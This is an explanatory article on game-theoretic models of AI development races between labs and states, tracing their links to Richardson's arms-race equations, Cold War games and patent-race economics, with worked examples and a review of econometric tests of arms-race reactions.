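# Game-theoretic models of AI development races and their descent from arms-race models

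## What an AI race model is and which older models it draws on

An AI race model is a formal model in which two or more developers compete to advance artificial intelligence and can go faster by accepting more risk. The developers may be companies or states. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built such models since at least 2013, mostly to explain why a developer who fears a disaster would still go faster and make one more likely.

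Some developers describe themselves in these terms. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down is very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In September 2026 Amodei went further and called for the industry to slow the growth of capabilities until safety research and institutions catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) records that the heads of several rival firms soon voiced support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives two reasons why a sincerely worried laboratory might still hurry. Arriving earlier improves its odds of commercial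 leadership, and it bears only part of the danger its speed adds, because the rest falls on everybody else.

### The basic concepts, with one example

Suppose two laboratories, the players, are both close to building the same powerful system. Each must choose a strategy, or plan of action, which here means either working carefully or rushing. A payoff is the value of an outcome to a player, written as a number. Finishing first is worth 5 and finishing second is worth 1. If both laboratories make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first, so each expects a payoff of 3 before counting any damage. If only one rushes, it is certain to finish first. But rushing is dangerous, and if either laboratory rushes, both suffer the same expected damage. The table shows one laboratory's payoff when the damage is small and when it is large.

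| The laboratory | Its rival | Payoff if the damage is 1 | Payoff if the damage is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| works carefully | works carefully | 3 | 3 |
| rushes | works carefully | 4 | 2 |
| works carefully | rushes | 0 | −2 |
| rushes | rushes | 2 | 0 |

With a damage of 1, a player does better by rushing whatever the rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful and 2 instead of 0 if the rival rushes. Both therefore rush and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a damage of 3, the best choice depends on the rival. If the rival is careful, a player gets 3 by being careful and 2 by rushing. If the rival rushes, the player gets −2 by being careful and 0 by rushing. This is a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice.

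An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The prisoner's dilemma above has one equilibrium, in which both players rush. The coordination game has two, one in which both are careful and one in which both rush, and the theory does not determine which one the players will reach. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Once both are at the same shop, neither gains by going to the other one alone.

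The example also shows that greater danger does not always lead to more restraint. Even if the damage is raised to 100, a laboratory whose rival is rushing still does better to rush, because the damage will happen anyway and working carefully would only mean coming second as well. A player will pause while its rival races only if its own rush would add to the danger the rival has already created. Researchers disagree about how much fear alone can restrain players. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the prospect of coming second can reduce the value of waiting so much that players race however large the catastrophe is. Roussel and colleagues find that once states consider it bad enough to lose control of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans in virtually every economically relevant domain), each prefers to pause even if the other keeps racing.

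The two laboratories face a single moment of danger, whereas models that follow a race through time need a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan works through a hazard of 1 percent a month that lasts for a year. The monthly hazards add up to 0.12, so the probability of a disaster within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the disaster can happen only once. When danger accumulates over time, going slower is not automatically safer, because a slower laboratory has more time to learn about safety before it reaches each new level of capability but also spends more months exposed at each level.

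### Three older literatures

Two of the likely ancestors of these models come from the study of military rivalry. Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. In his model, each country adds arms in response to its rival's arms and slows down as its own stock becomes a burden. The reaction coefficient measures how strongly one side responds to the other. Nobody in the model weighs options. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, quotes Richardson's remark that the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

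The games associated with RAND, an American policy research organisation, treat arming as a deliberate choice. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma there in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named it. In the arms-race version, each country decides whether to arm. Both do, and both end up worse off than if neither had. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that rivals share an interest in avoiding the worst outcome, which gives them something to bargain over even while they compete. In 1978 Robert Jervis gave an influential account of the security dilemma, in which a country that arms for its own protection alarms its neighbours, above all when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

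Economists separately modeled races between firms to invent something. Glenn Loury (1979) and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) studied how market structure affects the speed of discovery, using models in which each firm makes a single decision about how much to invest in research. Christopher Harris and John Vickers later let firms observe and respond to each other's progress, so a firm that falls behind may reduce its effort. Gordon Tullock's work on contests (1980) provided a formula for competition over a prize. In its simplest version, a firm that makes 60 percent of the total effort has a 60 percent chance of winning, so extra effort improves the odds without making victory certain. Patent-race economists were also already using hazard rates to model discovery. In Loury's model, a firm's spending sets the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery. Several AI race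 models apply the same mathematics to the chance of catastrophe.

### What the AI papers cite

Citations in the AI papers help show whether the papers descend from this older work or only resemble it. This evidence is imperfect, because a writer can absorb an idea without citing its source or cite a classic out of courtesy.

The best-known early AI race model provides almost no evidence that such models descend from arms-race models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calls its subject an "AI arms race", but all seven of its references concern advanced AI and its dangers or the hazards of information. It cites no work by Richardson or Schelling and no patent-race papers. It draws on earlier theory for the general idea of an equilibrium, which is used throughout game theory.

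Descent from the Cold War games is much easier to show for a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which models two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. As prior work, it cites Schelling, Jervis, Glenn Snyder's 1971 article on the prisoner's dilemma and chicken in international politics, and a 1985 article on arms races and cooperation by George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson. Its references include neither the patent-race models nor Richardson. Roussel and colleagues likewise place their model in a line of work that includes the study of arms races and nuclear deterrence.

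Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* draws on economic models of patent races, Tullock's contests and wars of attrition. In a war of attrition, each side holds out in the hope that the other will give up first. John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in biology in 1974, and economists later adopted it. Drew Fudenberg had himself co-written one of the 1983 patent-race models. Gan cites the same economists and uses a Tullock-type contest formula to allocate the commercial prize.

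Other papers don't fit neatly into any of these lines. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, cite both Schelling on restraint between rivals and the patent-race literature. They say their model is formally closest to games of strategic experimentation, in which players learn about an uncertain option by trying it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* builds on the theory of when to delay an irreversible investment. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have been doing well.

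AI race models therefore draw on several older kinds of model, sometimes within a single paper. Models of states tend to draw on Schelling and the Cold War games, and models of firms on patent races. The evidence for Richardson's influence is the weakest of the three. Neither the 2013 paper nor the RAND report cites him, and the surveys of earlier work in Gan's paper and in both papers by Fudenberg and Koh omit him. Since there is little sign that AI race models borrowed from his equations, a comparison between them has to rest on their similar structure.

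### How an AI race differs from an arms race

AI race models differ from arms-race models in where the danger comes from. In an arms race, a country is threatened by its rival's weapons and protected by its own, whereas in most AI race models the technology itself is dangerous, whoever builds it. Roussel and colleagues explicitly draw this contrast with nuclear weapons, since an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens its developer as well as the rival. This is a shared risk. Han and colleagues' basic model instead uses a private risk, which falls only on the player who took it, so a developer who skips safety work may lose its own gains while the others carry on. They report that their conclusions still hold when the setback spreads to other participants.

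A country that fears its rival's missiles has a reason to build more of its own, whereas a laboratory that fears its own AI system has a reason to slow down, even if it has no rival. In *Racing to Ruin*, even a monopolist stops once the added danger outweighs the added profit. Some AI race models also include fear of a rival. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a level of enmity towards the others, and at the highest level they consider, a team regards a rival's safe success as just as bad as a disaster. Teams that hostile have much the same reason to race as countries in an arms race.

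AI race models also differ from Richardson's in that they include catastrophe in the mathematics, as a loss or as a hazard rate. Richardson's equations trace the growth of armaments and do not include a decision to use force. He interpreted runaway growth as leading to war, although, as Smith points out, it could in principle end in bankruptcy instead. Researchers can use AI race models to calculate how likely a disaster is under different rules, which Richardson could not do, but the answer depends on how much danger they assume at the start.

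Smith repeats the historian Joseph Maiolo's warning that the sporting metaphor is misleading, because athletic races have clear start and finish lines and arms races have neither. Many AI race models, however, do have a finish line and a winner.

| Model | How the race ends | Who suffers from a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The team with the highest score builds the first AI | All teams |
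| Han and colleagues | The first to complete a set number of steps takes the main prize; ties share it | The unsafe developer, in the basic model |
| Abraham and colleagues | Exactly one country is first | Both countries |
| Gan | Laboratories reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field; earlier arrival improves the odds of the prize | All laboratories |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | No finish line; each firm decides when to stop for good | Both firms |
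| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | No finish line; firms can pause and resume | Both firms |

Rivals have less reason to cooperate in a race that ends. Players who expect to keep meeting, with no known last round, can restrain each other by threatening to retaliate later. If everyone knows which round is the last, the threat fails in that round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the start. A race for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance) need not have a known end date, but Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of AGI as a single event that ends the game. The loser then has no later round in which to punish the winner, so the threat of future punishment deters less when AGI is more likely to arrive soon.

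Patent races are closer to the AI models than arms races are because they have a finish line and a prize, but they lack a shared risk of disaster. A firm that loses a patent race has wasted its research budget, but its competitor's haste cannot destroy the whole industry. Fudenberg and Koh identify this shared risk as the feature that distinguishes their model from the patent-race literature. They also remove the finish line, so they ask how far firms will push the technology before stopping rather than which firm will finish first.

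## Richardson's equations of mutual arming

Richardson's model has neither a finish line nor a prize. It follows the arms of country A, written x, and of country B, written y, through time, t:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The derivative dx/dt is the rate at which A's arms grow, for instance in units per year. The reaction term, ky, raises this rate by k units a year for every unit of arms that B holds, and k is called A's reaction coefficient. The fatigue term, −ax, lowers the rate because A's existing arms are a burden. The grievance term, g, stays constant regardless of either side's arms. The letters l, b and h are the corresponding constants for B.

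In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) explained that g and h represent feelings about treaties rather than about arms, and can be positive or negative. He left country names out of the equations because he supposed the motives were common to mankind, though their strength could differ between nations. He thought it instructive to treat large groups of people as if their behaviour followed fixed laws, provided one remembered that "such a treatment is a caricature".

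If both countries scrap all their arms, x and y are zero and A's arms grow at the rate g, so a country with a grievance starts to rearm at once. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quote Richardson's conclusion that mutual disarmament without satisfaction is not permanent.

### Equilibrium and stability

Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, which requires ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Substituting one equation into the other gives the levels at which both countries come to rest:

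x₀ = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y₀ = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

This is an equilibrium in the physicist's sense, a point of rest, and not in the sense of game theory.

Whether the countries reach equilibrium depends on how they respond to a disturbance. Suppose A acquires one extra unit of arms and keeps it. B's resting level rises by l/b, which raises A's resting level by (k/a) × (l/b), or kl/ab. If kl/ab is less than 1, each round of responses is smaller than the last and the disturbance dies out. If it is greater than 1, each round is larger. The equilibrium is therefore stable when fatigue outweighs reaction, meaning that ab is greater than kl.

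The formal proof measures each country's distance from equilibrium, X = x − x₀ and Y = y − y₀. The grievances then drop out, leaving dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. The solutions are sums of terms that grow or shrink like e^(λt), where λ satisfies λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. The two values of λ are

λ = ½ [−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]

The number under the square root is positive, so both values are real and the countries' armaments do not oscillate. The lower value is always negative, and the upper one is negative only if (a + b)² is greater than (a − b)² + 4kl, which simplifies to ab > kl.

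### A worked example

Let a = b = g = h = 1, and let both countries start with no arms. If k = l = 0.9, then kl is 0.81, which is less than 1, and each country's arms settle at 1.9/0.19 = 10. If k = l = 1.1, then kl is 1.21. The formula gives an equilibrium of −10, which no country can reach, and both countries' arms grow without limit.

| Years after the start | Arms of each country if k = l = 0.9 | Arms of each country if k = l = 1.1 |
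|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

A forecaster who estimates the reaction coefficient at 1, give or take 10 percent, cannot say whether the two countries will settle down or keep arming indefinitely. The first year's figures hardly help, because they differ by only a tenth between the two outcomes. Even an error about one country can be serious. If k stays at 0.9 but l rises to 1.1, their product is 0.99 and the countries still settle, but at 190 and 210 instead of 10.

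In the unstable case, two countries can also race when neither has a grievance against the other. If g and h are −1, so that both are content, and k and l stay at 1.1, the equilibrium becomes a threshold at +10. The countries disarm if both start with 9 units and race if both start with 11. Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed on aggressive intentions was defensiveness, which in his notation means that they mistook a large k for a large g.

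### What the coefficients mean

The same equation can be interpreted in several ways. Smith points out that the coefficient a could measure fatigue, as Richardson intended, or how quickly a country moves towards the level of arms it wants, or bureaucratic inertia.

The choice of interpretation matters when a coefficient changes. In the stable example, both countries settle at 10. If a and b measure fatigue, doubling them means that arms have become twice as burdensome, and the countries settle at about 0.9. On the bureaucratic reading, each country wants 0.9 units for every unit its rival holds, plus 1, and closes the gap at the rate a. The equation for x is then dx/dt = a(0.9y + 1 − x), which is identical to the original when a = 1, but doubling a only means that both countries reach 10 sooner. A low a here describes a ministry that carries most of last year's budget forward whatever its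 leaders want, and changing a means reforming the ministry.

There is a similar ambiguity about what countries react to. In one version Richardson considered, a country responds to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, so that dx/dt = K(y − x) − ax + g. This expands to Ky − (K + a)x + g, the same form as before. A coefficient of 0.9 on the rival's arms and 1 on the country's own could therefore describe a frightened country with a fatigue of 1 or a competitive one with a fatigue of 0.1. The competitive version is always stable because (a + K)(b + L) exceeds KL, where L is B's response to the gap. Richardson had no doubt that this kind of rivalry had some effect, but he thought it an inadequate description because arms races do occur.

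Even x and y are open to interpretation. Körner (1996), in *Richardson on war*, reads them as spending per year. The economist Kenneth Boulding took them to be levels of hostility. When Richardson fitted the model to the years before 1914, he subtracted each side's exports to the other from its defence budget, so trade counted as negative armament.

### More than two countries

Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them would be stable alone. If fatigue and grievance are again 1, and each country reacts to each of the others with a coefficient of 0.6, any two of them alone would settle at 2.5. With all three, each country's combined reaction to its two rivals is 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue, so all three arm without limit. For n identical countries, stability requires a > (n − 1)k, where a is fatigue and k is the reaction to each rival. With five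 countries, k must therefore be less than a quarter of a.

*A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) requires only that fatigue exceed the reaction coefficient for three identical parties to be stable. This condition is too weak, because fatigue must exceed twice the coefficient. The paper's example of a stable trio, with a fatigue of 0.1 and a reaction coefficient of 0.05, lies exactly on the stability boundary.

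Their more original contribution is a third party that calms the other two, such as a peacekeeping force whose involvement rises with the arms of both sides and pushes both down. In one of their examples, the fighting parties' arms rise and fall in a permanent cycle, which cannot happen between two countries following Richardson's equations. A regulator that tightened its rules whenever laboratories sped up might have the same effect. Beckmann and colleagues also show that the race ends on a plateau if there is a limit to how fast a country can escalate, because fatigue keeps growing with the stock of arms while the response to the rival levels off. Arms can grow endlessly in Richardson's model because it assumes that a country goes on responding in the same proportion however many arms both sides have.

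### Countries that stop to think

The countries in Richardson's model act without stopping to think. Economists usually assume that people do think, so they had something to add to the model. At RAND, Intriligator (1964) restated it in *Some simple models of arms races* as a pair of reaction curves, each showing a country's best stock of weapons for any given stock held by its opponent. In 1975 he derived equations of Richardson's type from explicit objectives, using the best strategies for fighting a nuclear war.

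Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, show how such a derivation works. They begin with a war in which each side decides how fast to fire its missiles and whether to aim them at enemy missiles or cities. If the country that strikes first attacks both kinds of target, its best plan is to start with missiles, which limits retaliation, and switch once to cities. The result of the war depends on the initial stocks of missiles, so the model yields an index of how well any combination of A's and B's stocks protects each country. In peacetime, each government divides its national product between consumption, new weapons and the upkeep of old ones to maximize its combined benefit from consumption and security over time.

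The reaction and fatigue coefficients now reflect a country's incentives rather than its national temperament. A rival's new missiles reduce the country's security, which can make it worth buying more missiles of its own, while upkeep and lost consumption discourage further purchases. A more accurate missile could quickly change the coefficients.

Brito and Intriligator report that the equilibrium is stable if both governments are short-sighted, but may not be if each uses current levels and rates of growth to forecast the other's future arms and plans its own purchases accordingly. The existence of an equilibrium also depends on the technological assumption that each additional weapon adds less to a country's security than the one before.

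### Increasing returns

Twenty-five years later, the same two economists turned against the Richardson model, arguing that it assumes constant or diminishing returns to scale in weapons production and that a new framework should replace it. In *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, Brito and Intriligator (1999) argue that modern weapons depend more and more on electronics, computers and software, so their production has increasing returns, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Software is the clearest case because it is expensive to write but almost free to copy, so the cost per weapon falls as the number of weapons rises.

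With increasing returns there can be several stable equilibria, whereas Richardson's straight lines cross at most once. Suppose each country wants 2 units of arms plus half of what its rival has. Once the rival has more than 10 units, large-scale production becomes worthwhile, and the country wants 12 units plus half of what its rival has. The two countries settle at 4 units each if both start low and at 24 each if both start high.

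In Richardson's stable case, a one-off cut does not last, because both countries drift back to the same equilibrium. But in the example with two equilibria, a treaty that brought both countries from 24 to below 10 would let them fall to 4 and stay there without further enforcement. Brito and Intriligator therefore see arms control as a way to move rivals to a lower equilibrium, which leaves both better off. Increasing returns also favour whichever country already dominates a technology, and Smith adds that this gives weaker opponents a reason to fight by other means, such as terrorism.

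The argument defeats the equations if they are taken literally, as a claim that a country responds in fixed proportion. The looser idea that each side arms because the other does survives, since the countries in the example above still react to each other. Intriligator and Brito (2000), in *Arms Races*, suggested that the theory of repeated games might provide a new foundation.

### What x and y could stand for in an AI race

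Computing power, or compute, is the nearest equivalent to a stock of weapons. A laboratory can count its chips, and fatigue clearly corresponds to the burden of powering them and replacing them as they age. Research spending is closer to the defence budgets that Richardson used, and fatigue would then reflect the patience of investors or taxpayers. However, two laboratories with equal budgets may make very different progress.

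Rivals probably care most about capability, but it fits the equations worst. It has no natural unit, so there is no obvious way to say that one system is 10 percent more capable than another. It also does not wear out, since a laboratory that has learned to build a system does not forget how. This suggests that a and b are close to zero. If they are zero, ab cannot exceed kl, and even the weakest reaction produces a runaway race. The equations can give a stable result for capability only if something else restrains growth in place of fatigue, for instance if each advance is harder to make than the last.

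Laboratories might also react to a rival's latest release rather than to its overall capabilities. Beckmann and colleagues analyse a version of the model in which each side responds to the change in the other's arms. If each answers an increase with a smaller one, both return to the levels they would have chosen anyway, and the strength of fatigue affects only how quickly they get there.

AI that speeds up AI research raises the objection about increasing returns again, in a sharper form. Brito and Intriligator were concerned with the cost of making weapons, but a stockpile of missiles does not design better missiles. A sufficiently capable AI system could help to design its successor. The simplest way to represent this is to add a term sx to A's equation and sy to B's, where s measures how much a laboratory's present capability adds to its own progress. In the stable example, with a fatigue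 of 1 and a reaction of 0.9, the effect depends on the size of s:

- Above 0.1, the two laboratories race without limit, although they would have settled down without the new term.
- Above 1, a laboratory accelerates even if it has no rival, so an agreement that removed all reaction would not stop it.
- Above 1.9, the leader pulls further and further ahead. In Richardson's own model, two countries with the same coefficients always draw level, even in a runaway race.

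Returns increase in the full sense if s rises with capability. Suppose s is 0.001 times x for one laboratory and 0.001 times y for the other, and that the two start with equal capability. Their capabilities settle at about 11 if they start below roughly 89, and grow without limit if they start above it. If the multiplier is 0.003, there is no level at which they settle. A race could therefore look stable for years and then become unstable once capability passed a threshold that nobody had located in advance. Returns increase only if AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder. If the problems get harder faster, returns diminish, and a model of Richardson's kind can still serve as a rough description.

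## Do states arm in response to each other? The statistical record

In Richardson's model, two countries can drive each other's arms upwards only if k and l are greater than zero, meaning that each country arms because its rival does. The claim that states behave this way is the action-reaction hypothesis. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, argued in a speech on 18 September 1967 that a build-up by either superpower would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". Michael Krepon quotes the passage as the best definition of the idea in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

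McNamara used the hypothesis to explain why the United States had not built a heavy defence against Soviet missiles. He expected Moscow to add enough missiles to cancel out the advantage, as University of Toronto Libraries' *18 September 1967* recounts. In the same speech, *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), he also argued that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case". If both governments plan this way, each builds against a threat larger than the real one and so gives the other a real reason to build more.

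The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked this account in two 1974 articles. *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* collected 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the annual statements of US defence secretaries. If worst-case planning drove the race, the forecasts should have been too high. But Soviet deployments exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and the top of it in 42. *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* showed that the US budget for strategic forces, measured in 1974 dollars, fell from more than $19 billion in its peak years, between 1956 and 1961, to $6.77 billion in 1974. From 1961 onwards it shrank by about 8 percent a year.

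These figures are hard to reconcile with an American spiral, but they cover only strategic forces, and other measures moved differently. By Wohlstetter's own count, the number of offensive warheads rose by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, while their average explosive power fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level. A falling budget also does not show that a country is ignoring its rival. In Richardson's equation, with a reaction coefficient of 0.9 and a fatigue coefficient and grievance term of 1 each, a country with 30 units of arms facing a rival with 20 cuts its arms at a rate of 11 units a year. It would cut them at a rate of 29 if it ignored the rival.

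Wohlstetter's more lasting objection was that governments sometimes respond to a threat by doing nothing. McNamara himself argued against building a heavy missile defence because the size of the Soviet missile force would have made it futile. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defence partly because it underestimated future Soviet rockets. Wohlstetter wrote that if "reaction" includes cuts and inaction as well as increases, the action-reaction hypothesis is "simply a portentous tautology". The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American institute that rejects the hypothesis, likewise points to American build-ups that the Soviet Union did not answer and Soviet build-ups that followed American restraint. A useful test must therefore specify which response counts, how large it should be and when it should appear.

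### From equations to a regression

Regression is a statistical method that finds the coefficients with which an equation comes closest to the recorded figures. Smith, Sola and Spagnolo (2000), in *The Prisoners' Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, write the usual regression for the first of two countries as

Δm₁(t) = α + βm₂(t) + γm₁(t−1) + δz(t) + ε(t)

Here m₁(t) is the country's military effort in year t, and Δm₁(t) is the change since the year before, which replaces Richardson's continuous rate of growth because governments set budgets once a year. The constant α corresponds to grievance, β to the reaction coefficient and γ to fatigue, so γ should be negative. The term z(t) represents other influences, such as national income, and the error term ε(t) covers whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The rival has a matching equation. Evidence of an arms race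 of Richardson's kind requires a positive and statistically significant β.

Suppose the estimates are 0.2 for β and −0.4 for γ, and the rival permanently adds 10 units. The country adds 2 units in the first year and 1.2 in the second, and ends up 5 units higher. A researcher who looked only at the first year would miss more than half of the response.

Before estimating anything, the researcher has to make several choices that Richardson left open:

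- **Lags.** A government may respond to its rival's current budget, last year's budget or a programme that began five years ago. If two countries respond to each other within the same year, each budget is partly a cause of the other, and an ordinary regression can't easily separate the two effects.
- **The measure of arms.** Smith lists the logarithm of military spending, its share of national income and physical counts such as warheads. Comparing spending also requires an exchange rate, and the choice of rate can change the result. Money measures what a country puts in, which may be a poor guide to the force it gets.
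- **The errors.** The simplest methods assume that the unexplained part of one year's budget is unrelated to the next year's. A war or a coup that affects several years breaks this assumption.
- **The budget constraint.** Two countries with growing economies may both spend more on arms without taking any notice of each other. Economists therefore usually add national income to the equation.

Trends can also mislead, because any two series that rise for decades will look closely related even if they are unrelated. Econometricians therefore check whether the series are cointegrated, meaning that some fixed combination of them keeps returning to a stable level. Without cointegration, a strong relationship between them may be a coincidence.

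### What the tests found

Richardson's test covered 1908 to 1914. He treated each of the two alliances that went to war as a single country and compared their military spending with his equations. Spending grew exponentially, as the unstable version of the model predicts, and he took this as support for the model. He acknowledged that other wars had not followed arms races.

*Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2008) describes the evidence on the superpowers as ambiguous and heavily dependent on how researchers specify the equations, even though the Cold War inspired McNamara's doctrine and so should have been the easiest case.

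India and Pakistan provide the best evidence for Richardson's model. Their military spending in constant dollars followed a fairly stable action-reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997. Smith reports that the pattern then seemed to break down, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Dunne and colleagues also note that the apparent arms race disappeared when Oren (1994) took account of the level of hostility between the two countries.

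Researchers have often tested whether Greece and Turkey arm in response to each other, with contradictory results. Karamanis and Kechrinioti (2023), in *The Greek-Turkish rivalry*, list six earlier studies that found an arms race, three that found partial evidence and six that found none. One of the studies that found a race, Majeski and Jones (1981), covered 1949 to 1975 and found that each country responded to the other's current military spending. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, found that the two countries' spending was cointegrated, but not in the way Richardson's model implies.

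Smith, Sola and Spagnolo instead treated each country as choosing every year between spending a high or a low share of national income on its military. The two levels averaged about 6.5 and 4.4 percent for Greece, and about 5.3 and 3.9 percent for Turkey. They used the model to estimate the chance that each country would stay at its level or switch, and to sort the years from 1958 to 1997 as follows.

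| Years | Greece | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–60 | low | low |
| 1961–67 | low | high |
| 1968–73 | low | low |
| 1974–83 | high | high |
| 1984–88 | high | low |
| 1989–97 | low | low |

The data were clearly inconsistent with tit-for-tat, in which each country copies what the other did the year before. They were consistent with independence, meaning that each country's chance of switching levels did not depend on the other's level. Each country had at least an 86 percent chance of staying at its current level for another year. Smith and colleagues conclude that political and bureaucratic inertia explains the figures better than a response to the rival.

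The table shows clear evidence against tit-for-tat, since Greece kept its spending low throughout seven years of high Turkish spending. The evidence that the two countries armed independently is weaker. They changed spending level only six times in 40 years, too few for a test to detect a moderate response. Turkey spent at its high level in 10 of the 15 years when Greece did, but in only 7 of the other 25. That association comes from a single episode, which began when Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 and both countries moved to the high level. They may have armed because they feared each other, or each may have responded separately to the same crisis.

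Karamanis and Kechrinioti extended the period to 2020 and found that an unexpected rise in one country's spending had no effect on the other's. Their Bayesian method combines the data with a prior, a starting assumption about the likely values of the coefficients. The prior sets the expected effect of the rival's past spending at zero and has considerable weight in their main estimates. This helps prevent false patterns in a short series but also makes a real response harder to detect.

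Dunne and colleagues pooled data on many countries, drawn from a database of 136 for the years 1988 to 2003, rather than following one pair of rivals. Rivals' military spending had a small positive effect on a country's own spending, but it was statistically insignificant. Spending in a country's wider "security web", which includes neighbours and regional powers as well as enemies, had a clear positive effect. Governments may respond more to a dangerous region than to a single enemy, although neighbours may also be responding to the same events. The main estimates give every country the same reaction coefficient, which could mask strong reactions in a few rivalries.

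Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, surveyed this literature and concluded that the strength of the interaction between rivals is unlikely to stay constant over time. They also warned that a study of two countries can miss the wider strategic setting. Smith summarises the survey as finding limited evidence for stable Richardson-type equations. This conclusion isn't fully independent of the tests, because Smith co-wrote several of them. The failure to find a stable coefficient is a problem for anyone hoping to use one in an AI race model. Even for India and Pakistan, an estimate from before 1997 would have been a poor guide to later years.

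### Different causes, same figures

Even with better data, the identification problem would remain, because different models can predict the same observations. In Richardson's test, for example, if two countries have equal arms and the same coefficients, his equation becomes dx/dt = (k − a)x + g. With no grievance (g = 0), arms grow at about 5 percent a year whenever k − a is 0.05. This happens with a reaction (k) of 0.9 and a fatigue (a) of 0.85, or with a reaction of 0.05 and no fatigue. Arms also grow at this rate if neither country reacts to the other but each military establishment obtains a budget 5 percent larger every year. A researcher therefore cannot tell from seven years of steady growth whether it came from fear of a rival or pressure at home.

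A third country can produce the same pattern. Greece and Turkey both belonged to NATO and both faced the Soviet Union, so a rise in the Soviet threat could have raised both budgets even if neither was responding to the other. A regression that leaves out the Soviet Union might show an apparent Greek response to Turkey.

Expectations are harder to deal with, because they can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. If country A learns that B plans to build missiles in five years and starts building its own at once, A's arms rise first. A regression on past spending would then suggest that B was following A. Mistaken forecasts also distort the estimated size of the reaction. Wohlstetter found that Soviet forces grew, on average, by at least twice as much as American officials predicted. If Washington had built one missile for each Soviet missile it expected, but had expected only half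 of those built, a regression on actual Soviet missiles would have put its reaction at about 0.5 instead of 1.

A change in one country's arms that had nothing to do with its rival or with any danger they shared would make it easier to tell whether states respond to each other. If a budget crisis forced B to disarm and A then disarmed too, A's decision would be much harder to attribute to its own domestic politics. Such episodes are rare, and a crisis severe enough to cut one country's budget often affects its neighbours.

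### Joint hypotheses and the choice of specification

Every regression tests the action-reaction hypothesis together with assumptions about measures, lags and functional form, so a failed test shows that at least one of these is wrong, but not which. This is the joint-hypothesis problem, which philosophers of science call the Duhem-Quine problem. For example, the change after 1997 might mean that India and Pakistan had stopped reacting to each other, or that they were reacting as strongly as before but with nuclear weapons, which total military spending measures poorly. Smith notes that Donald MacKenzie has examined the same problem in the history of nuclear weapons technology.

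The opposite danger is that a researcher can keep changing the assumptions until the result looks right. Three measures of arms, three choices of lag, two sample periods and the option of including national income make 36 possible regressions. Even if neither country reacts to the other, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will find a significant reaction in almost two of them on average. Smith warns that such a search can continue until the result confirms what the researcher already believed. A sceptic can likewise search for a specification in which the reaction disappears. A single positive or negative result is therefore weak evidence unless it holds under reasonable changes in specification, and most of the Greek and Turkish results do not.

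### Weapons that come from home

The main rival explanation is that countries buy weapons for domestic reasons. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, considered the action-reaction scheme "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". He based this on histories of individual weapons systems, which he thought showed that armaments policy followed its own imperatives. In the United States, a laboratory may want to develop a missile because it can, a manufacturer may want the contract, and the air force may not want to lose money to the navy. The US congressman Les Aspin said in 1974 that the real competition was between the army and the navy and never with the Soviet Union.

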